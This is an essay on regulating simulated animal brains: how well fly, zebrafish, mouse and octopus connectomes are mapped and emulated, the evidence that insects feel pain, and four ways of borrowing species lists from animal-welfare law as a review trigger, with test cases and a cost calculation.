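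Recordings of the zebrafish larva's brain are better than the models of it. Researchers can film more than 70,000 of its neurons at once because the animal is transparent. They have scanned its whole brain several times, but the maps need a lot of correction. Janelia, the American research campus behind the male fly map, puts the work on one six-day-old larva at about 35 person-years and describes it as unfinished. A Harvard conference abstract, *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions in the whole brain*, describes how a team recorded one fish's neurons and muscles while the fish watched moving images, then mapped its brain. Fly modellers have no comparable data and must combine the wiring of one fly with recordings from others.

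Sources disagree about whether anyone has modelled a whole fish brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists larval zebrafish, worms and flies as animals for which scientists have basic models of every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say that zebrafish models are generally neither whole-brain nor built from a connectome, and their examples fit that description. One model covers about 3,000 neurons that control eye movements. Another, simZFish, steers a robot that uses sight to hold its position in moving water. A third, which is closer to a forecast than to an emulation, predicts the activity of nearly the whole brain from its earlier activity, but it has no body and doesn't model how the fish senses anything.

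A mouse has about 70 million neurons, but the largest dense map still covers only the cubic millimetre of visual cortex described earlier. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. According to Asimov Press, existing models cover only regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* adds that supercomputers can run simplified networks of mammalian size. But without a connectome, modellers have to fill in most of the wiring from statistical rules, so a network with as many neurons as a mouse brain is still not a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

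Nobody appears to be emulating a cephalopod or a decapod. Zanichelli and colleagues chose worms, zebrafish, flies, mice and humans as the animals used in most of the field's work. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, list an octopus among the animals with partial maps, but no crab, lobster or prawn. Their list of complete maps includes the larva of a sea squirt, which belongs to the same phylum as people but is not a vertebrate, so no licensing rule covers it.

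| Animal | Wiring mapped | What runs | Directive 2010/63 | Sentience Act 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 neurons, in several individuals | partial models with a virtual body and a few behaviours | not covered | not covered |
| Fruit fly | about 166,700 neurons | whole-brain models, some with a virtual body | not covered | not covered |
| Zebrafish larva | whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | single circuits and forecasts of activity | covered once it can feed | covered, no life stage given |
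| Mouse | about 0.2 per cent of the brain | models of brain regions | covered | covered |
| Octopus | part of the brain | no known emulation | covered | covered |
| Crabs and lobsters | no known connectome | no known emulation | not covered | covered |

The bottom two rows contain the animals that legislators argued about in 1993, 2010 and 2021. If a regulator copied the Sentience Act's list into a rule on simulated brains, the rule would cover lobsters, although no simulated lobster brain exists, and would omit the one animal whose whole brain hobbyists are already simulating.

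### The fly and the fish larva

The mismatch is sharpest between the fruit fly and the zebrafish larva, whose brains have similar numbers of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the larva's brain at about 100,000 neurons at five to seven days old, and Janelia's count for a six-day-old is about 140,000. An adult fly's brain has 130,000 to 140,000, and the nerve cord and sensory fibres bring the total to about 166,700, so the fly may have more neurons. Yet the directive covers the larva once it can feed and doesn't cover the fly at any stage.

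The larvae that scientists have mapped are also close to the point where legal protection begins. The first whole-brain scan sharp enough to show synapses came from a five-day-old larva. If the team had killed it a few hours earlier, its connectome would have been almost identical, but its legal status could have been the same as a fly's.

Behaviour doesn't put the fish clearly ahead either. A zebrafish larva can learn to avoid a place where it received electric shocks. Flies also learn to avoid harm, and they court, fight and remember the outcome of earlier fights. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the adult fly's behaviour substantially richer than the larva's, partly because the larva is young.

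Neuron counts can't settle which of the two is more likely to feel pain. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a person, but few people conclude that it feels three times as much. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly helps coordinate movement, and fewer than 9 million are in the neocortex. The counts do show that legislators can't have left out the fly because its brain is too small, unless they also meant to leave out the larva.

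A better reason for the law to include the larva is that it is a fish. It has the basic vertebrate brain plan, it will grow into an animal with about 10 million neurons, and studies of its relatives have produced a lot of evidence about pain. This is a good reason to protect a living larva but a weaker one to protect a simulation. Most of the legal difference between a simulated larva and a simulated fly is based on ancestry.

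### Evidence that insects feel pain

Flies might still belong outside the line if the evidence for feeling in insects were much weaker than the evidence for crabs. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) checked this by applying the LSE team's eight criteria to six orders of insects, scoring adults separately from young.

| Order | Criteria met by adults | Criteria met by young |
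|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 3 or 4 | fewer than 3 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4, in the last stage before the pupa |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 or 4 | fewer than 3 |
| Beetles | fewer than 3 | fewer than 3 |

Adult flies therefore scored higher than true crabs, which had met five criteria, and much higher than lobsters, which had met three. On the LSE scale, a score of six counts as strong evidence. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion.

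Andrew Crump and Jonathan Birch worked on both reviews, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. The score for flies combines findings from fruit flies, mosquitoes and other species, and no single species has to meet all six criteria. The count, which gave a roundworm three points, has the same weaknesses for insects as for lobsters. Even so, a legislator who accepted this method for decapods would need a reason to reject it for flies.

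The low score for bees probably reflects the state of research more than the bees themselves. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders at a harmful 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both kinds held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more as the sugar water in the unheated ones became weaker. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so they were making the decision in the brain, not just reacting less to heat.

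In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons and colleagues touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, these bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did.

That result answers part of an old objection. Eisemann, Jorgensen and colleagues pointed out in *Do insects feel pain?* (1984) that insects often behave normally after severe injuries. An insect with a crushed foot keeps putting its full weight on it, and a locust may go on feeding while a mantis eats it. These observations are hard to reconcile with pain as people know it. The bumblebees show that at least one kind of insect does attend to an injury, but they don't explain why the locust keeps feeding. Insects may feel some kinds of harm and not others, or a dying locust may have nothing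 to gain from stopping.

Shelley Adamo (2019), a biologist who studies insect behaviour, raises different doubts in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* Insects are under strong pressure to keep their brains small and energy-efficient, and she thinks a capacity for felt pain would add substantially to the brain's size and energy use. She also notes that engineers can give a robot pain-like behaviour without giving it pain. The first argument depends on how many neurons felt pain requires, which nobody knows. The second is weaker against living flies than against simulated ones, because no engineer designed the living fly's behaviour to look like pain.

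This evidence supports Birch's modest claim that adult insects are sentience candidates, though it doesn't show that flies feel pain. It is also at least as strong as the evidence for animals that the UK Parliament has already recognised as sentient. In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee noted that discussion of sentience was "gathering momentum" for some insects and arachnids, and asked for a clear process for reviewing such evidence. But the definition it wants other welfare laws to adopt excludes insects, so the change would help lobsters considerably but not flies.

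### The fly goes online

The male fly's connectome was public before it drew wide attention. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the release of the finished data to 8 June 2026. The paper appeared in *Cell* on 3 September, and on the same day Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly in Minecraft that flew, groomed itself and looked for food, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Within two weeks other people had made simulated flies play Doom, park cars, slice kebabs, solve a Rubik's cube and post on LinkedIn.

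In *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, Pinheiro (2026) describes one Minecraft version of the fly brain. Its makers dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, which left about 6.3 million connections, roughly a quarter of the number in Berg and colleagues' map. Each neuron follows the simple leaky rule from the 2024 fly model. The compressed wiring takes up about 23 megabytes and is included in the game modification, so anyone who installs it has a copy of the map, even if they don't know what a connectome is.

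No species line blocked the work at any point. The fruit fly connectome data carry a Creative Commons licence whose main condition is that users credit the people who made the map. One project, Fly64, puts the fly into Super Mario 64 but requires users to supply their own copy of the game. Webb found it amusing that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fruit fly has over its connectome.

Some people found the virtual fly disturbing, and one Reddit user suggested that it was being tortured. Mineault wrote his guide partly to calm such fears. He states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He supports this by pointing out that in most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the signal doesn't run all the way from the senses through the connectome to the body, so the fly's own circuits explain little of what viewers saw.

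Such demonstrations are no evidence of a mind, but his argument shows only that they are poor copies, which is not the conclusion he states. The argument will also stop applying as the demonstrations improve. He describes a full loop through an intact connectome as "a research-grade problem", and Minnick and colleagues have already made some progress on it with an untrained fly that followed odours to their source. That fly probably isn't conscious either, but the reason can't be that "most of the demos aren't real".

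Webb agrees that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, and he doesn't want anyone to stop simulating it. Scientists have bred and killed many millions of fruit flies, so he thinks it would be "absurd and inconsistent" to draw the line at a simulated one. But he is uneasy about the lack of respect shown to it, for two reasons. First, the connectome came from a living animal, and people who treat a fly's brain as a toy may do the same when the next one comes from a cat or a human baby. Second, some future sentient software might descend from an architecture like the fly's. He admits that the second reason is highly speculative, and a regulator could ignore it without losing much.

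The first reason is more useful to Webb, who worries about habits, because the September episode created several. People now expect a brain map to be free, small enough to share, and ready to put in a game the same week. These expectations did no obvious harm to a crude simulated fly. They will be harder to change if the next map is of an animal that Webb and Mineault would both worry about.

### What a vertebrate tripwire would catch

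A rule copied from the vertebrate line would require a review of any simulated vertebrate brain. If the regulator read "brain" loosely, the rule would already cover the robot that holds its place in a stream and the column of mouse cortex, though there is little reason to worry about either. If she required a whole brain, say 90 per cent of the neurons, the rule would so far have covered at most the model that forecasts a fish's brain activity, and only if recordings count as a copy.

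The stricter version would soon come into use. *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that one of the world's leading brain research centres is shifting from fruit flies to a tiny transparent fish, *Danionella cerebrum*. *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe* (Bahramani, 2026) reports that Janelia is developing a research platform for this fish. The fish has no bone above its brain, so scientists can film individual neurons throughout the adult brain without surgery. An emulation built from an adult would avoid the difficulties about larvae, because the source animal would be a protected vertebrate on any reading of the law.

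A rule triggered by vertebrate emulations would therefore cover the next big step in the field and be easy to check, which are serious points in its favour. It would also cover the animals for which the evidence of sentience is strongest. There is a case for not regulating fly models before then, and if none so far feels anything, leaving them out will have been right.

But it would have been right by luck. The same rule would exclude a fly emulation that guarded its injuries, learned from pain and sought relief without being trained to. It would also exclude an equally good bee emulation. Flies and bees have a reasonable claim to precautions by the standard that Parliament accepted for crabs, and they are the animals that laboratories can currently copy most faithfully. But adding insects to the list would also bring in every one of September's games.

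The rule would also take effect late. People have been building on whole-brain fly models for about two years, and a strict vertebrate threshold would have required no review of that work. Any software, customs and commercial interests that grew up around the fly models would be in place before the first simulated fish brain triggered a review.

Regulators might get little warning even then. Smith took two days to go from a published fly map to a running model, although he could have started in June. Janelia asks researchers who want the fish map before publication to fill in a form, a safeguard the fly map lacks. After publication, anyone with a laptop could give each fish neuron the same simple rule used in the fly models, and a regulator would probably first learn of it from a video of the result.

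## Four ways to build a tripwire from these laws

A regulator who wants to know about a simulated fish brain before she sees a video of it could borrow from animal law in four ways. She could copy its species list. She could copy the list but count only simulations that reach a stated fidelity. She could drop the list and have a committee apply evidence criteria to each type of simulation. Or she could use the list only to decide who needs a licence and an ethical review, and reserve pauses and bans for specified findings.

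### Five test cases

None of these five simulations exists yet, though parts of some do.

1. A fly. The model has all of an adult fruit fly's neurons, synapses that change with experience, and sensors for damage. It guards a burned leg, although nobody trained it or fitted it to do so.
2. A zebrafish larva. The source animal was six days old. The model has nearly all of its neurons, matches recordings from living larvae and hunts in virtual water. Nobody has tested how it responds to harm.
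3. A mouse's cortex. The model copies the neocortex and nothing else, so it has no brainstem and no body.
4. An octopus. This is a faithful emulation, and it learns to prefer a chamber that relieves an injury, as living octopuses do.
5. A mixed network. The developers took a copy of a fly's brain, removed 5 per cent of the neurons, put a piece of copied mouse hippocampus in the gap and rewired the joins by hand.

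The mixed network is plausible because similar combinations already exist. *The digital sphinx* joined a worm's nervous system to a fly's body, and DesktopFly, one of the demonstrations Webb mentions, combines wiring from two separate fly maps.

Scoring the designs requires a view of what should happen in each case, and people could reasonably dispute the one used here. By Birch's standard, the simulated fly and octopus deserve precautions because they reproduce behaviour that makes the living animals sentience candidates. The larva and the mixed network need examining because nobody knows what they can do.

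A simulated cortex on its own probably doesn't need to be examined. In an earlier paper on organoids, Birch defended his brainstem rule by pointing out that people agree a brain-dead human is not sentient, and that current organoids have no working brainstem. The same reasoning applies to a simulated cortex, though the argument is a little weak because a brain-dead person's cortex has stopped working too. If a developer feeds the simulated cortex a steady signal that does the brainstem's job of keeping it awake, somebody should examine it as well.

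### Copying the list

The simplest rule would require anyone who simulates the brain of a vertebrate or a cephalopod to get the same permission they would need to experiment on the living animal. An official would only have to ask which animal the developers copied.

This rule is based on parity between animals and their copies. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggested that an experiment too painful for an animal may also be too painful for its emulation, and he called for "virtual lab animal ethics". The philosopher Susan Schneider has similarly proposed that any AI system should get the legal protection other sentient beings get if there is some reason to think it is conscious. Birch objects that parity can also reduce protection. Where the law doesn't protect laboratory rats, a developer could argue that her software deserves no more protection than a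 rat does.

The simple rule covers the larva and the octopus. It misses the fly, and it requires a full licence for the mouse's cortex, which doesn't need one. It can't classify the mixed network, because the list doesn't specify how much of a mouse a model must contain to count as a mouse.

Rules on animals that carry human cells offer little help with the mixed network. In *Beyond human dignity concerns*, Ishii (2026) reviewed such policies in the United States, Japan and China. They generally aim to prevent the creation of animals that might acquire human-like dignity, and they differ widely in their concern for the animals' welfare. Ishii found that the three Rs become harder to apply when an animal has several human organs. Officials can still default to the rules for pigs when a pig has human organs, but the default for the mixed network would be rules for flies, which don't exist.

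### Adding a fidelity test

The regulator could exempt the cortex but still cover the larva by counting only simulations that are close enough to the animal. For example, she could require at least 90 per cent of the source animal's neurons and a reasonable match with recordings from living animals.

She would need a measure of fidelity that laboratories accept, and they don't have one. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, has called for such measures. If laboratories agreed on them, she could use them, but scientists would have chosen them for scientific purposes. A model could match a mouse's visual system almost perfectly and still get the mouse's response to injury completely wrong.

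The test also depends on how much is known about the living animal. An octopus emulation might be faithful, but no one could confirm it, because there are no recordings of most of an octopus's neurons to compare it with. The rule would therefore cover better-studied animals first, the same bias that affected the scores for crabs and prawns.

This design clearly exempts the mixed network, which is the wrong result. The network has 95 per cent of a fly's neurons, so it counts as a faithful simulation of a fly, but flies aren't on the list. It has only a tiny fraction of a mouse's neurons, so it's exempt as a very unfaithful simulation of a mouse.

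### Replacing the list with a committee

A committee could ignore ancestry, look for the signs in the LSE report, and ask whether the developers had put each one there. This is the only one of the four designs that would cover the fly. It would also cover the octopus, but not the cortex.

It would struggle with the other two cases. It can't judge the larva's response to harm until somebody runs the model and simulates an injury. The mixed network has no living counterpart, so the committee couldn't compare its behaviour with a real animal's. The committee could still shuffle the wiring and see what changed, but it would have much less evidence.

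A committee is also slow. The LSE team drew on more than 300 studies to assess two groups of animals, while a student took two days to turn a published fly map into a running model. So the committee would have to assess broad types of simulation and hope that new versions didn't differ much from the one it had examined.

West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, worries instead about who makes the decision. Scientists can estimate how likely a system is to be sentient, but how likely it must be before the law applies is partly a moral question. West argues that Birch's framework leaves such questions to scientists who aren't accountable to the public. He recommends formal expert elicitation, an established method of collecting specialists' opinions that makes their value judgements visible. EFSA's experts did something similar in 2017, when they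 estimated the probability that livestock foetuses are conscious. If a committee reported a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the fly was sentient, a minister who considered that too low for legal protection would have to take responsibility for that judgement.

That assumes the minister has to respond. Even for living animals, Britain still lacks the review process that Veit and his co-signatories asked for. A regulator who set up a committee for software would need to give it deadlines and some power. Otherwise, ministers could decline its recommendations, as they can with those of the committee on animal sentience.

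### Using the list for licensing

In the last design, the list decides only who must apply for a licence. A developer whose model contains brain parts copied from any listed animal submits a short application. A panel approves simple cases quickly and examines the others. It can pause or ban work only after a finding specified in advance, such as that a model guards an injury without being trained to.

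Birch's licensing scheme is the closest published proposal. He wants companies to need a licence if they are trying to create an artificial sentience candidate, or if their work carries even a small risk of creating one. To get the licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing the code if necessary. He tentatively suggests that the code should require

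- a rationale that weighs the benefits, such as replacing animal experiments, against the risks
- an independent panel to evaluate the rationale
- immediate publication of any behaviour that scientists treat as a marker of sentience in animals
- openness about how many sentience candidates the company is producing, and of what type.

He takes the model from animal research. In Britain, scientists may not experiment on protected animals entirely in secret, but the panel members who review their plans must keep the plans confidential.

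Birch's scheme has no species list, so a developer has to judge the risk in her own work before she knows whether she needs a licence. Birch suspects that the vast majority of AI researchers see no such risk in their work. A list that includes mice has the advantage that anyone who copies a mouse's brain has to apply for a licence, regardless of her views on consciousness.

A pause also suits software better than it suits animals. If a panel interrupts an experiment on an injured mouse, the mouse is still injured and someone may have to kill it. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can be "stopped, deleted, restored from backups". A stopped program computes nothing, so it can't suffer while the panel decides, and the laboratory can resume from the same point.

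This design covers the larva, the octopus, the mixed network and the cortex, though the cortex requires only a short application. It misses the fly because flies aren't on the list.

### Results

"Caught" means that a simulation that deserves attention gets it.

| Simulation | List as it stands | List with fidelity test | Committee | List for licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly that guards a burned leg | missed | missed | caught, but only after it has run | missed |
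| Zebrafish larva | caught | caught | can't classify until tested | caught |
| Mouse's cortex | needless restriction | rightly left alone | rightly left alone | needless restriction, but a brief one |
| Faithful octopus | caught | caught, if anyone can measure its fidelity | caught, but only after it has run | caught |
| Mixed network | can't classify | missed | can't classify | caught |

All three designs that use the list miss the fly, the simulation somebody is most likely to build first. The committee catches it but is the slowest and most expensive of the four. Copying the list is the cheapest and easiest to explain, but it gets only two of the five cases right. Using the list for licensing does better, mainly because a mistake means the developer has to file an application rather than give up the project.

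The regulator could repair the licensing design without a new list by applying the specified findings to every simulation, whatever animal it came from. The fly would need no licence at the start, but its developers would have to report that it guards its leg, and the panel could then pause the work. This repair shares the committee's strength and also its main weakness, since nothing happens until the sign appears.

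### Running ahead of the technology

Birch's run-ahead principle addresses this delay. It holds that regulation of sentient AI should always go further than current technology would justify, to allow for credible future developments. He worries that the first sentience candidate might arrive without warning, and he thinks mass suffering is much easier to prevent than to reverse. He compares the situation to that of fast-growing chicken breeds, which a government could have restricted fairly easily in the 1950s, before an industry depended on them.

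The principle doesn't determine how strict the early rules should be. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Birch thinks the proposal deserves discussion but finds its scope hard to define. The ban could include every neuron-by-neuron emulation of a sentience candidate's nervous system. Since Birch counts adult insects as candidates, it would then cover faithful fly emulations, and possibly much of the work leading up to them.

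Under Birch's PARC tests, a precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how we treat other risks. A ban on fly emulation would probably fail the necessity test, because licensing could reduce the risk enough and do less harm. Birch wants citizens' assemblies to make such judgements and offers his own scheme as one option for them to consider.

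For flies, running ahead might mean adding insects to the list now, with registration as the only duty. But hundreds of hobbyists have used the fly's connectome, and few would register their projects. It would be better to put the duty on the few laboratories that map brains rather than on hobbyists, because mapping a brain takes so much equipment and labour that nobody could do it unnoticed. A regulator could ask these laboratories to give notice before they publish a map, and to state what a model built from it would contain.

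### Ways around each rule

A developer might try to escape a species list by relabeling her model, for example by calling a copied zebrafish brain a "fish-inspired controller". This shouldn't work for long if the inspector can see the files, because the wiring would match a published map. It would probably still match if she removed the weaker connections, as the makers of one Minecraft fly did. A new network trained to imitate the copied brain's outputs would be harder to detect. But such a network is a simulation, not an emulation, and any sign of pain in it would be weaker evidence that it feels pain.

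She could also choose her source animal to suit the rule, for example by scanning a fish larva just before it can feed.

A fidelity threshold gives developers a reason to leave out part of the brain. Most of a mouse's neurons are in its cerebellum, so a model without it would have fewer than half of the mouse's neurons, far below the threshold, but could still include the neocortex and the brainstem. People born without a cerebellum have difficulty moving and speaking, but they are plainly conscious. The regulator could name the regions that matter instead of counting neurons, but she would then have to decide which regions those are.

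Two developers could also split a model so that neither part reaches the threshold. One could publish the brain without its brainstem, and the other could publish the brainstem as an add-on for any user to attach. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover whatever people can readily assemble from the published parts.

A developer can also make sure that a committee looking for signs of sentience finds none. The developer could build a model without a body, which can't guard a wound, or train a simulated mouse until it stopped limping. Companies have already done something similar by instructing chatbots to describe themselves as non-sentient, as Birch points out. An inspector should therefore ask to see earlier versions of a model and any training that changed how it responds to harm.

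If a pause follows only from a finding, the licensing design gives laboratories a reason not to test. Birch's duty to publish doesn't solve this, because it applies only to observations that researchers have made, so the licence would have to require tests. For the mice with human brain tissue, Lavazza supports a proposal by Nita Farahany and Anil Seth to monitor welfare at intervals set in advance. For a simulated brain with fixed connections, it would make more sense to require tests after each substantial change to the model.

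Some of these evasions are harmless. A developer who removes the pain system from a simulated mouse to avoid the rule has done what Sandberg recommends as a precaution. Removing the cerebellum instead lowers the neuron count but probably does little for the mouse's welfare. A good rule would make removing the pain system the easiest way to avoid regulation, for example by quickly exempting any model shown to have no means of registering harm.

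### The cost of a badly placed line

A line can be wrong in two directions, and a little arithmetic shows how the strength of the response affects where it should go. Let *p* be the chance that a simulation can suffer. Let *m* be the harm that a restriction would prevent if it can, and *n* the cost of the restriction if it can't. Leaving the simulation alone has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *n*. The restriction is worth having when the first is larger, which works out as

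*p* > *n* / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose that *m* is 99 for every response. A short application with a burden of 1 is then justified when *p* is above 1 per cent, a full licence with a burden of 5 when *p* is above about 4.8 per cent, and a ban with a burden of 99 when *p* is above 50 per cent. On the invented figures used earlier, the crude copy of a mouse's brain (1.5 per cent) would need an application and the faithful copy of a bee's (6 per cent) would need a licence, but neither would justify a ban.

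The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The less burdensome a response is, the more widely it can apply and the less evidence it needs. This is the main argument for deciding who must apply separately from who must stop. It holds only if the less burdensome response prevents some harm. If nobody reads the applications, *m* is zero, and no chance of suffering is high enough to justify requiring them.

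The value of *m* also depends on how many copies people run. A laboratory that keeps its model on one computer can do only limited harm. If it publishes the model and ten thousand people install it, any suffering multiplies and no regulator can recall the files. Publication should therefore meet a higher standard than private research, even for the same model.

On the other hand, restrictions may now face more opposition. In 2024, Birch saw little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems. Since then, a company has attracted millions of views with a virtual fly, and Mineault reports that people launched cryptocurrencies based on the flies of September 2026. Most of this has no scientific value, but it creates a group of people who would object to a rule. The field is still small enough that licensing the professionals would be manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that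 it has at most about 5,000 people, including those in overlapping areas.

### Who should run the system

All four designs rely on a public body to apply them, and Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that one body should have so much power. He argues that an emulation depends completely on whoever controls the computer, because only that person can provide certain things it needs and is free to withhold them. An emulation becomes less vulnerable if more people can provide what it needs, or if the person in charge has less discretion.

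Licences and review boards reduce discretion, but Chomanski points out that the officials who run them have their own interests. Companies might capture a licensing body. Researchers who study review boards for experiments on people have found little solid evidence that the boards protect anyone, partly because there are no agreed measures of success. He also notes that the American Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and that critics think officials enforce it poorly.

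For human-like emulations, he therefore prefers competition. Emulations that earned money could pay agencies to protect them, and leave an agency that did the job badly. They might also be able to choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes. But he concedes that this probably won't work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts or compare providers. He suggests letting other people sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages. This would discourage abuse and give outsiders a reason to look for it.

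He sees two problems with his suggestion. Those who sue would profit from abuse, though he hopes the developers' insurers would work to prevent it. Countries might also compete for research by narrowing their definitions of abuse, and he isn't sure how to stop that.

The third problem is that a court can't award damages for cruelty to a simulated mouse until a legislature has decided which simulations cruelty law covers, so legislators would still have to draw the line. Lawsuits would also do little about a hobbyist with no money. Chomanski expected emulation to need so many staff and resources that it would be hard to hide. That is still true of mapping a brain, but September's simulated flies ran on home computers. His suggestion would work better as a check on a licensing body than as a replacement for it. For example, an animal charity could challenge a licence in court if the panel had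 ignored a finding.

Three recent statements from the field and from official advisers start from other concerns, and none bases its proposals on a list of species. Zanichelli and colleagues describe their 2025 report as primarily technical and leave out ethical and social questions. Carboncopies wants better scientific standards. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, is about technology that reads or influences the human brain, but it recommends that governance be proportionate to "both present capabilities and plausible future developments", which is close to Birch's principle.

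### The objection from live animals

A serious objection to all four designs is that they could prolong experiments on living animals. If a simulated mouse needs months of paperwork, a scientist may decide to use a real one. The real mouse can almost certainly suffer and the simulated one probably can't, so the rule would have increased suffering. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread started by Braathen, one contributor thought a virtual fly could be a "huge animal welfare win" if it replaced the billions of flies in laboratories, but became less confident after reading how simplified Eon's model was.

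The objection is strongest against a ban and weakest against a short application. In Europe, a scientist who wants to use a live mouse already has to wait up to 40 working days for a decision. If a panel cleared most simulations within a week, simulation would still be the quicker choice.

Simulations also don't automatically replace animal experiments. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an accurate simulation will probably require tests on laboratory animals first. A model might need years of recordings from living mice before it spared any. Lavazza makes a similar point about organoids, which many people expected to reduce animal experiments. The Stanford team used them to create a new kind of laboratory mouse, with a breeding protocol that involved killing most littermates with an intact cortex. A developer who asks for lighter treatment because her model will spare animals should therefore have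 to name the experiments it will replace.

The number of runs also matters. On the earlier figures, a living mouse is about 65 times as likely to be sentient as a crude copy of its brain. If each run hurt a sentient copy as much, and for as long, as the experiment would hurt a mouse, replacing mice with the model would reduce expected suffering only if the team ran it fewer than about 65 times for each mouse spared. Researchers value simulations partly because they can run them thousands of times. But most of those runs needn't involve anything like an injury, and a team studying navigation or vision can leave out the damage signals. The panel could allow such work without a limit and ask for a justification only when a laboratory plans to simulate harm repeatedly in a model that might feel it.
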